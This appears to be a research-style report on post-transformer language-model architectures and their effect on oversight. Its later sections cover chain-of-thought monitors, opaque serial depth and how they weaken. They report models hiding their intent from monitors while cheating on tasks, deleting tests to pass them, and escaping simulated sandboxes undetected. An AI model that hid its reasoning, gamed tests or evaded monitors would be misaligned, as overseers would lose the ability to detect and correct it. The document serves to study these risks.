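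Left-to-right models can use masking too. Xu and colleagues added a second training task with some input tokens hidden, and estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced a small model's error on repeated text from 4.015 to 3.805 by replacing some tokens with random ones, training on some texts backwards and sometimes having the model predict a token further ahead.

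Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise helped left-to-right models but did not close the gap. The results with strong weight decay cast doubt on that conclusion for small datasets. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods only on 100 million tokens and in models of up to 664 million parameters, so the result with 10 billion tokens of code could still hold.

### Predicting representations instead of words

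Diffusion models still have to produce every word, which Yann LeCun argues is the wrong target for learning how the world works. If a video shows a cup sliding off a table, no model can predict where each shard will land, and one trained to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on such details. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts only an abstract representation of what comes next.

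A JEPA has an encoder E that turns the visible part of a video, x, into vectors. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the missing or future part, y. A predictor P then tries to get from one to the other, and training reduces the distance

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the positions of the shards, and keep the fact that the cup breaks. They could also make the distance zero without learning anything, by giving every video the same vectors. A common safeguard is to make E′ a slowly updated copy of E instead of training it directly on the loss.

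LeCun's case also rests on planning. A system that can predict the results of its actions can compare several plans before acting, and comparing short descriptions takes less work than generating a video of each outcome. He also makes the argument, discussed earlier, that errors compound in word-by-word generation.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known test. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a predictor how a robot arm's movements change the scene. To move an object, the system starts with a picture of the goal, tries out many possible movements in the predictor, carries out the first step of the one that ends closest to the goal, and then plans again. In laboratories absent from its training data, it succeeded at picking up and placing objects 65–80% of the time. These tasks were short and the system had a picture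 of each goal, so they are only a first step towards long-term planning.

There is much less evidence on language reasoning. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos only when connected to a language model. *LLM-JEPA* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, adds a JEPA objective to the fine-tuning of ordinary language models, using pairs such as a description and the matching code. This improved their results on several tasks, including school mathematics, but the models still learned to predict the next token and wrote their answers that way. Neither result shows that a JEPA can replace a language model on long mathematical or programming problems. Using a JEPA also doesn't require giving up attention, because it is a training objective, and V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers.

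### Neural operators for physical data

Neural operators replace the transformer when the input is a continuous field. They learn to turn one field into another, such as today's air temperatures into tomorrow's. One common type breaks the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights and adds everything back together. This spreads information across the whole field without comparing every pair of points. The same weights can work on a finer grid because they apply to waves rather than grid points.

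Accelerated Understanding, co-founded by Caltech's Anima Anandkumar, announced a model of this kind in August 2026. It accepts 5 trillion data units in one prompt, about 5 million times as many as leading language models, according to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Reuters report. The planned uses include chip design and forecasts of extreme weather.

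A grid with 1,000 points along each of three dimensions has a billion points, so 5,000 snapshots of one quantity, such as temperature, would contain 5 trillion numbers. Temperatures at neighbouring points are usually similar, so a model can summarise them with little loss. The words in a contract don't vary smoothly in this way, and one changed digit can matter as much as the rest of the page. We therefore can't infer from the 5 trillion figure how well such a model would handle a long text.

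## What today's leading models are built from

By the end of 2026, most of the leading open-weight language models had replaced much of their full attention with sparse attention or recurrent layers, but none of the large ones had dropped attention altogether. The leading closed models may have changed in similar ways, but their developers disclose too little to tell.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

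*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the models' architecture and number of parameters as undisclosed. The two models have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards. Their system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes their training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. A company can change the architecture in a new training run or keep the old one. The most specific public information is still Kahn's report that OpenAI had looped part of Astra, and the response from OpenAI researchers, who said they had limited the technique. Neither reveals how Astra's tokens exchange information.

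Google described its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025 as mixture-of-experts transformers. That rules out a model with no attention, but not one in which most layers are recurrent, because people call those transformers too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash as the model's origin. The only Gemini 4 model in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list is Gemini 4 Argon. The list also includes two open models with unusual designs, RecurrentGemma and DiffusionGemma, which show that Google has worked on alternatives but not that Gemini uses them.

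A model's speed and price can't show whether it is a hybrid. A fast, cheap model might have recurrent layers, but it might also be smaller, run on better chips or earn its developer less money. Lambert's even odds that one of the three leading closed models is a hybrid are therefore still a guess.

### Open-weight models by type

Developers of open-weight models usually publish a configuration file with the weights, so outsiders can check what each layer does. The sizes in the table come mostly from Raschka's gallery, which had 102 models in September 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026), an analysis of that model by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the type of attention for several of the other models.

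| Type | Model | Total parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 2025 |
| Full attention | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2025 |
| Full attention | MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 2026 |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 2026 |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 2026 |
| Sparse attention | GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 2026 |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2026 |
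| Sliding windows and full attention | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | April 2026 |
| Hybrid | Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 2026 |
| Hybrid | Ring-2.5-1T (Ling family) | 1 trillion | 2026 |
| Hybrid | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 2026 |
| Hybrid | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 |
| Hybrid | AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | November 2026 |
| Hybrid with sparse attention | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 2026 |
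| Looped | Ouro | 2.6 billion | 2025 |
| Looped | Nanbeige 4.2 | 3 billion | 2026 |
| No attention | xLSTM | 7 billion | 2025 |

The looped and attention-free models in the table are much smaller than the others. Several model families have changed type within two years. Qwen and Kimi went from full attention to hybrids. GLM went from sparse attention to a mixture of sparse attention and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer Moonshot developed for Kimi Linear. MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention.

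*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models will converge on designs with both a compressed memory and an exact record of the text. In one of its small experiments, a recurrent model with a memory of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong. Adding one attention layer eliminated the errors, but it also gave the model much more memory, so the two versions did not have equal resources.

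Chen and colleagues also surveyed 140 models. They say the results are consistent with a move towards hybrids but don't prove one, because released models differ in data, training and size as well as architecture. Developers may also choose hybrids simply because hybrids need less computation and memory to run. The theoretical argument doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning or use tools, as the leading models do.

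### Inside Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. K3 uses 104 billion of those parameters for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts, from which the router picks 16 for each token, plus two more that process every token.

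K3 has 93 layers. According to the configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* model profile, every fourth layer and the last one use full attention. That makes 24 attention layers and 69 KDA layers, a ratio of about one to three. The attention layers use the compressed keys and values that DeepSeek introduced, with an added gate on the output. Like Kimi Linear, K3 has no position rotation and relies on the recurrent KDA layers for word order.

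The configuration lets us estimate how much memory K3 needs for its context window of about a million tokens. Each KDA layer has 96 heads, and each head stores a 128 × 128 matrix. At 4 bytes per number, the 69 KDA layers need about 434 MB in total, however long the text is. Each attention layer caches 512 numbers per token, so at 2 bytes per number, the 24 attention layers need about 25 GB for a million tokens. If all 93 layers were attention layers like these, they would need about 95 GB.

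K3 also changes how information moves from layer to layer. In the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, all layers' outputs get the same weight in the sum. The output of an early layer becomes one term among many, and later layers have to produce larger outputs to make a difference. Attention residuals replace this sum with a weighted average. Layer l has a learned query vector wₗ, which it compares with a key kᵢ for each earlier output vᵢ:

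input to layer l = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where α = softmax(wₗ · kᵢ)

Attention residuals apply the attention formula across depth instead of across the text. The query is the same for every token, but the keys depend on the token, so the weights do too. To limit the data that chips have to exchange, K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of up to 12. Layer 50, for example, is in the fifth block and weights six inputs instead of 50: the original embedding, the outputs of the four finished blocks and the running sum of its own block. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. Attention residuals carry no information between tokens, so they don't replace ordinary attention or the recurrent layers.

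Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models tested. K3 is therefore good evidence that a hybrid can come close to the best models at a very large size, where MiniMax had feared hidden weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well a full-attention model would have done with the same training.

One result suggests that the million-token window matters less than one might expect. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 with the whole window and 91.2 when the software condensed earlier text each time the total reached 300,000 tokens.

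### Where the 2.5-fold gain comes from

Moonshot reports that K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as how much the model improves for a given amount of training computation. This means K3's recipe should need about 40% as much computation as K2's to produce an equally good model.

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the gain to the combination of KDA, attention residuals, the new mixture-of-experts design, and better training and data recipes. Only KDA changes how tokens exchange information. SemiAnalysis puts the gain from attention residuals alone at a factor of 1.25. If the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of 2, and KDA's share of that could be small. In the Kimi Linear experiments, replacing three quarters of the attention layers in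 a small model with KDA lowered perplexity by only about 2%.

Another developer has tested KDA against Gated DeltaNet, an older recurrent layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the prediction error by about 0.02, which means about 2% more probability for each correct token. Scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These gains are useful but far from 2.5-fold, and the experiments don't show how KDA compares with full attention.

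### K3.1 Pro and the closed models

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. Raschka notes that the model keeps all 69 of K3's KDA layers, but K3's 24 full-attention layers now use DeepSeek's sparse attention. Those 24 layers read at most 2,048 earlier tokens per query, or about 0.2% of a million-token text, so no layer in K3.1 Pro uses full attention.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before that date. This gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grew because no better open model appeared in the following month. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was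 177 days behind.

These gaps are a poor measure of architecture. At release, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models, while two older models with full attention, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind. The size of the gap also depends on computing budgets, data and release dates, and the closed laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models. Since nobody outside those laboratories knows what Fable 5.2 is built from, its lead isn't evidence for or against hybrids.

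### Why change is slow

K3 also has difficulty reusing work on shared text, which was one of MiniMax's reasons for giving up its hybrid. Suppose a coding agent sends a 100,000-token prompt, then sends it again with a new page at the end. To process only the new page, the server needs a copy of each KDA layer's memory from the exact point where the shared text ends, but it can't predict where that will be.

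Saving a copy of the recurrent layers' memory after every token would take 434 MB per copy, or 43 TB for the 100,000-token prompt. According to SemiAnalysis, servers instead save copies at wide intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next turn usually begins. For a million tokens, the copies saved at regular intervals alone take up about 14 GB. In practice, the memory needed for recurrent layers therefore grows with the text, though more slowly than a full KV cache.

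vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, had to change the core of its cache for K3. Its software had stored recurrent memories in blocks that covered several thousand tokens and could only match whole blocks. With blocks of 4,096 tokens, two prompts that shared their first 4,000 would have had nothing to reuse. The new version can match shorter stretches within a block. When it finds a match, it copies the saved memory before adding to it, so that other requests can still use the original.

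Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens, but only $0.30 for tokens that are already in the cache. In coding work, more than 90% of input tokens are cached. At 90%, the average price is $0.57. A hybrid that couldn't reuse text would lose most of that discount, which could easily cancel the savings from its smaller memory.

Recurrent layers also need their own low-level code for each kind of chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that when KDA generates a token, a head with vectors of d entries performs about 7d² operations and moves about 8d² bytes. That is less than one operation per byte, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, as it does with Mamba. The vLLM team combined several steps into one program to avoid extra memory reads and writes, and needed separate code for Nvidia and AMD chips. The fastest existing code didn't support K3's new activation function, a small part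 of the experts, so a slower version had to be used until the team added support. SGLang's *Kimi K3* describes how another serving system built a shared memory pool for the model.

K3 had help that most new designs don't get. Moonshot shared details with the vLLM team before release and contributed code. Moonshot also followed the team's suggestion to announce the model before publishing the weights, which gave the programmers time to finish. Nvidia and AMD engineers worked on the software too. A small lab with an unfamiliar architecture would probably have to do much more of this work itself.

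Testing a design at full scale is an even bigger obstacle. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training a model with 104 billion active parameters, as K3 has, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 740 times as much computation as each of the three larger models in the Kimi Linear comparison used. At 400 trillion useful operations per second on each chip and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $26 million. A fair comparison would need a second run with full attention.

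Developers therefore have to decide from much smaller experiments, which MiniMax found can miss weaknesses that appear only in larger models. A company that already has a reliable way to train full-attention models needs to expect a considerable gain before it risks switching. Sparse attention is a safer first step because developers can add it to a model they have already trained, as DeepSeek did with V3.2.

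### Bets on further change

Moonshot's K3 is the largest public commitment to a hybrid design so far. In August, SemiAnalysis predicted that Moonshot would replace the full-attention layers in a future model such as K4. These layers need less computation to generate text but more to process input, so they are poorly suited to agents that process far more text than they generate. Moonshot replaced them three months later, in K3.1 Pro.

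Some well-known researchers are also pursuing new designs. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, has moved to OpenAI to lead architecture research, and Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, has started a company. These moves show where experienced people expect progress, but not that a replacement for attention exists. Judging by his record, Shazeer may be as likely to improve the transformer as to replace it. After 2017, he proposed letting all query heads share a single set of keys and values, which was the forerunner of the grouped attention that many models now use.

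## Whether overseers could still read a model's reasoning

A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write a token. This limit helps people supervise it. When a problem takes thousands of dependent steps, the model has to work through most of them in its chain of thought, where people and other models can read them. A design that lets a model do more steps between tokens can leave overseers with less of its reasoning to read.

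In practice, the reasoning is usually read by another language model, called a monitor. Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass, and it writes in its reasoning that it could delete the test. A monitor that reads this can stop the agent before it acts. If the agent deletes the test without mentioning it in its reasoning, the monitor has to judge from the action alone, and deleting a test is sometimes legitimate.

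### The argument and its premises

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this kind of oversight. Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The argument has roughly four premises.

1. A hard task takes more steps in sequence than the network can do in one pass.
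2. Only written tokens can carry results from the end of one pass to the start of the next.
3. The tokens mean about what they would mean to a human reader, because the model learned to write from human text.
4. The model doesn't adapt its reasoning to mislead whoever reads it.

Besides the written tokens, the KV cache also carries results forward, by passing vectors from earlier tokens to later ones. But information in the cache can only move up through the network. Block 30's output for one token is available to block 31 for the next token, but never to block 5. In a model with 60 blocks, a chain of hidden steps can therefore pass through at most 60 blocks, and its result can return to the bottom only through a written token.

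This covers only tasks that are too hard for a single pass. On easier tasks, a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its plans even when it doesn't need to. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) draws this distinction. Training can change the habit in any architecture.

### How much a model can do between words

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure the part of a model's reasoning that people can't read. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. They want AI systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, so that long reasoning happens in a form people can read.

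The measure depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's tokens as readable if the model learned them from material that people understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the measured depth, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Ignoring this effect is a serious omission, but it lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model.

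For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate formula

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂n rounds, as with merging swaps in the shuffled-cup task. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and a million tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340 operations. A longer chain of thought barely changes the depth, because each written token ends one hidden chain of operations and starts another. Running all the layers four times per token would raise the depth to about 21,000. If the model fed its final vector back in place of a word 1,000 times, as Coconut does on a small scale, the depth would be 5.3 million. By their count, no open-weight reasoning model exceeds 17,000.

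The table applies their analysis to the designs in earlier sections.

| Design | What can carry hidden results forward | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Cache, upwards only | One pass |
| Hybrid with Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Fixed-size memory | Moderately longer than one pass |
| Looped model | The state, within one token | One pass through the loop × number of loops |
| Looped model whose first loop can read the last loop's cache | Cache, from top to bottom | Grows with the number of tokens |
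| Coconut | Final vector | One pass × number of thoughts |
| Test-time training | Changed weights | Grows with the number of updates |
| LLaDA | Nothing but text and masks | One pass |
| DiffusionGemma | Vectors passed on alongside the text | Grows with the number of passes |

Hybrids still mostly reason in text that overseers can read. Their recurrent layers update a hidden memory after every token, but software can merge the linear updates used in Mamba and DeltaNet, so the chain of hidden steps grows far more slowly than the text. Sheffield and colleagues still find Kimi K3's extra depth per layer somewhat concerning. The nonlinear updates in xLSTM can't be merged this way, so its hidden chain grows with every token.

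Fast parallel training requires mergeable updates, so developers already have a commercial reason to avoid long chains of hidden steps. That reason may weaken as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget, because models spend much of that training generating tokens one at a time anyway.

Looping raises the limit on hidden reasoning without removing it, with one exception. Sheffield and colleagues note that Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version that shares the KV cache between layers at different depths. The first loop for a new token can then read what the last loop computed for an earlier one, so hidden results can return to the bottom of the network. This change looks like a way to save memory, but it can remove the limit on hidden reasoning.

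Test-time training is harder to classify. TTT-E2E updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens, or about 100 times in a text of 100,000, and each update could in principle pass on hidden results. Pretraining also shapes those updates to be useful later. Sheffield and colleagues count such models as deep but consider most of these methods much less worrying than Coconut, and accept that others might classify them differently.

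### Diffusion models

LLaDA carries only words and blanks from one pass to the next, so its opaque depth is no greater than an ordinary transformer's. However, a diffusion model can write the end of its reasoning before the beginning and fill in hundreds of positions at once. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that its half-finished drafts will be harder to follow than a chain of thought, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. They also discuss a stricter definition that would allow only a few new tokens per pass.

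DiffusionGemma carries both text and vectors from one pass to the next. With about 12 passes per block, a hidden chain of reasoning could be around 12 times as long as one pass, or longer if the vectors carried over to the next block. Yet Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) conclude in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. They could often work out what the vectors represented.

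These findings are compatible because depth measures how much reasoning a model could hide, while the DiffusionGemma study examined what one model actually does. DiffusionGemma started as an ordinary language model and had relatively little retraining, which may explain why its vectors stay close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, could make the vectors much harder to interpret.

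### What models already do without writing

Recent tests suggest that single passes have become much more powerful. UK AISI, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says this is happening in some cases "faster than we anticipated".

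The researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

In a second experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes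 that took the most complicated actions. The experiment suggests that watching actions alone is becoming a weaker substitute for reading a model's reasoning, though it didn't test whether overseers can read that reasoning.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studies monitorability indirectly, through what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. It finds that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, so models will probably keep getting better at reasoning within a single pass even if nobody changes the architecture.

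Some architectural changes have also been found to improve unwritten reasoning, which matters because OpenAI reportedly looped part of Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), draganover recalculated OpenAI's trend without Astra and found Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If that is right, perplexity alone doesn't explain Astra's result, and looping could plausibly explain the rest. But the evidence covers only one model, and the figure comes from an AI-written summary.

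OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports about looping by saying that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes this as reassuring and guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. The post also cites an analysis of open-weight models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. On that trend, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long, close to the jump from 6 minutes to 40. A factor of two in depth may therefore not be small, although the match may be a coincidence, since the analysis had several confounding factors and repeated layers probably add less than new ones.

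Pachocki also said that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

### How training changes what models write

A model with an ordinary architecture can still leave what an overseer needs to know out of its written reasoning. OpenAI researchers showed this in 2025 by making a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward in reinforcement learning. A little of this training produced more capable and better-aligned agents, but with too much of it, the agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intent and still cheated on their tasks at a significant rate.

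Anyone who relied on the monitor alone could have concluded that the training had succeeded. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). Agents that hide their intent reduce coverage, and a check of legibility alone could easily miss this. The OpenAI researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, even if this has drawbacks.

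Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough to keep it reliable for overseers. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained models with monitors that were shown only the final output. Some models still learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, for two reasons. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise this to everything it writes, including its reasoning. And because innocent-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning before it. The researchers found two ways to reduce the problem.

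Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this and that more post-training made models in two open-weight families worse at it. But the November study found that control increased during reinforcement learning in models like Astra. Models trained on the written reasoning of a more controllable model also became more controllable. UK AISI likewise found recent models better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they rarely kept it up over tens of thousands of words.

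*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) notes that researchers still don't know whether better control makes models harder to monitor. A model that can avoid a topic when a user asks might not do the same to deceive a monitor. But *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* found that models became harder to monitor after seemingly harmless training to adopt a persona, even though nobody had trained them to hide anything.

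*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models that had learned to compress their reasoning or had been trained under pressure from a monitor. The method also improved models without these problems. The loss therefore looks reversible as long as the reasoning still passes through text. If a model reasons in vectors instead, training it to write more might only produce an explanation after the fact.

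### Measuring and decoding hidden reasoning

Guan, Wang and colleagues test monitorability in three ways in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They change something in the prompt that affects the model's behaviour and check whether a monitor can detect that effect from the reasoning. They also check whether the monitor can identify steps that a task requires, and whether it can predict a property of the output, such as a hidden shortcut. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

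On OpenAI's tests of this kind, Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Astra is the most important reportedly looped model to have been tested this way, but it also differs from earlier models in its data, size and training. A convincing test of whether loops caused the difference would train two models in the same way, with and without loops, match their abilities and compare their scores, and would also vary the number of loops. The closest thing to a direct study is of DiffusionGemma, which isn't a looped model.

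Looped models do have one advantage for decoding. Huginn and Ouro can make usable predictions after different numbers of loops, so software can turn the state into a probable word after each loop. In an informal test of the larger Ouro, the top prediction was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. An overseer could concentrate on the rest, where the extra loops changed the top prediction.

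This method produces only one word for each loop. If the predicted word changes from *approve* to *reject* on the third loop, the overseer knows when the model's prediction changed but not why. Many changes may also be only differences in phrasing. The model doesn't use these words to continue, as it must with the words in a chain of thought, so its state can contain a great deal that never appears in them.

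A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to translate vectors into sentences. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to be an incomplete substitute for a chain of thought. They also warn that if training rewards the translator for text from which another network can reconstruct the vectors exactly, the sentences may become a code, which could look like ordinary reasoning while hiding its actual content.

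### Avoiding, disclosing or accepting less readable designs

Some researchers want developers to keep reasoning readable even if models perform worse as a result. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that progress in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) takes a similar position but would also let developers translate a model's hidden reasoning into text. It adds that developers must show their models can't cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* goes further and proposes a design that does less hidden computation on easy tokens, to move more of the reasoning into text.

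Published results suggest that developers would lose little by avoiding loops and vector feedback, since looping has saved at most a modest share of training computation and Coconut has yet to match written reasoning on hard problems. That could change quickly if a laboratory found a much better design that used them. A company that still avoided them would then have to accept a weaker model or rely on its competitors to avoid them too.

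Others would let developers choose their designs but require them to disclose the consequences. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report opaque serial depth, including the greatest depth a model uses in practice. A company that keeps its architecture secret could report this depth as a multiple of a known model's. draganover asks laboratories to publish how unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. In 2025, Korbak and co-authors, including Pachocki, had asked developers to report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, this kind of evaluation becomes part of a report to the AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

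A single depth figure would leave two problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, points out that OpenAI might have set Astra's number of loops low and might easily be able to raise it. Ouro, a published model, got much worse with eight loops than with four, which offers some reassurance, but further training might change that. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI objects that a limit on depth means little unless it is very low. Complexity experts he consulted agreed that circuits with hundreds of layers can already do a great deal.

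OpenAI has stated its position most explicitly. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls chain-of-thought monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy", and Pachocki describes strengthening it as "a core goal of our current research program". Neither statement sets a maximum depth or promises to give up a model that overseers can't read. An OpenAI job advertisement mentions "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability", and draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing oversight beyond the chain of thought.

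A third group sees less reason to protect written reasoning. It was never a complete record of what a model computes, and critics consider it too fragile to build a safety strategy on. On this view, looping is no special cause for concern, since a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The comparison is fair when the depth is equal, but a developer can add loops far more easily than layers, and vector feedback removes the text altogether.

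A model's reasoning can help an overseer notice misbehaviour even if it isn't a faithful account of every computation. If an agent often deletes tests and mentions its plan to do so half the time, overseers have many chances to catch it. They have far fewer chances to catch a rare plan that the agent needs to carry out only once.

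## Whether interpretability, robustness and testing carry over

Overseers who can't read a model's plans in its written reasoning need other safety tools. They can examine its internal vectors, train it to refuse harmful requests and resist hostile text, and test it before release. Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers with frozen weights. Methods for examining a model mostly carry over to recurrent layers with some adjustment. It is less clear whether refusals and resistance to attack carry over, because almost no studies compare models that differ only in architecture. Testing has the most obvious problem because some of the new designs keep changing after the test.

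### What replaces the attention pattern

An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, so a researcher can check which tokens it weighted most heavily. The weights aren't a full explanation, but researchers can use them to decide where to look. A recurrent layer has no weight for each earlier token, because it merges all the tokens into one memory.

For some layers, researchers can reconstruct weights similar to attention weights. In a simple layer with a forget gate, an earlier token's weight is the dot product of its key with the current query, multiplied by the value of every gate applied since that token. With a dot product of 2 and ten gates of 0.9, the weight is about 0.7. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. Under the delta rule, they also depend on the keys of all the tokens between the earlier token and the current one.

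In return, researchers get one fixed-size state that contains everything the layer carries forward. They can copy it, edit it or move it to another prompt.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three transformer interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV: steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's internal vectors when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Adding it to the model's internal vectors should make the behaviour more likely. The tuned lens translates each layer's vectors into a guess at the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that extracts a fact from the vectors.

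All three worked to some extent. The fairest comparison was between Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. Steering Mamba's memory as well as its other vectors strengthened the effect slightly. To test probes, the researchers trained both models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. One common kind of probe, trained only on prompts without Bob, scored 0.76 at detecting the right answer in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, where 0.5 is chance.

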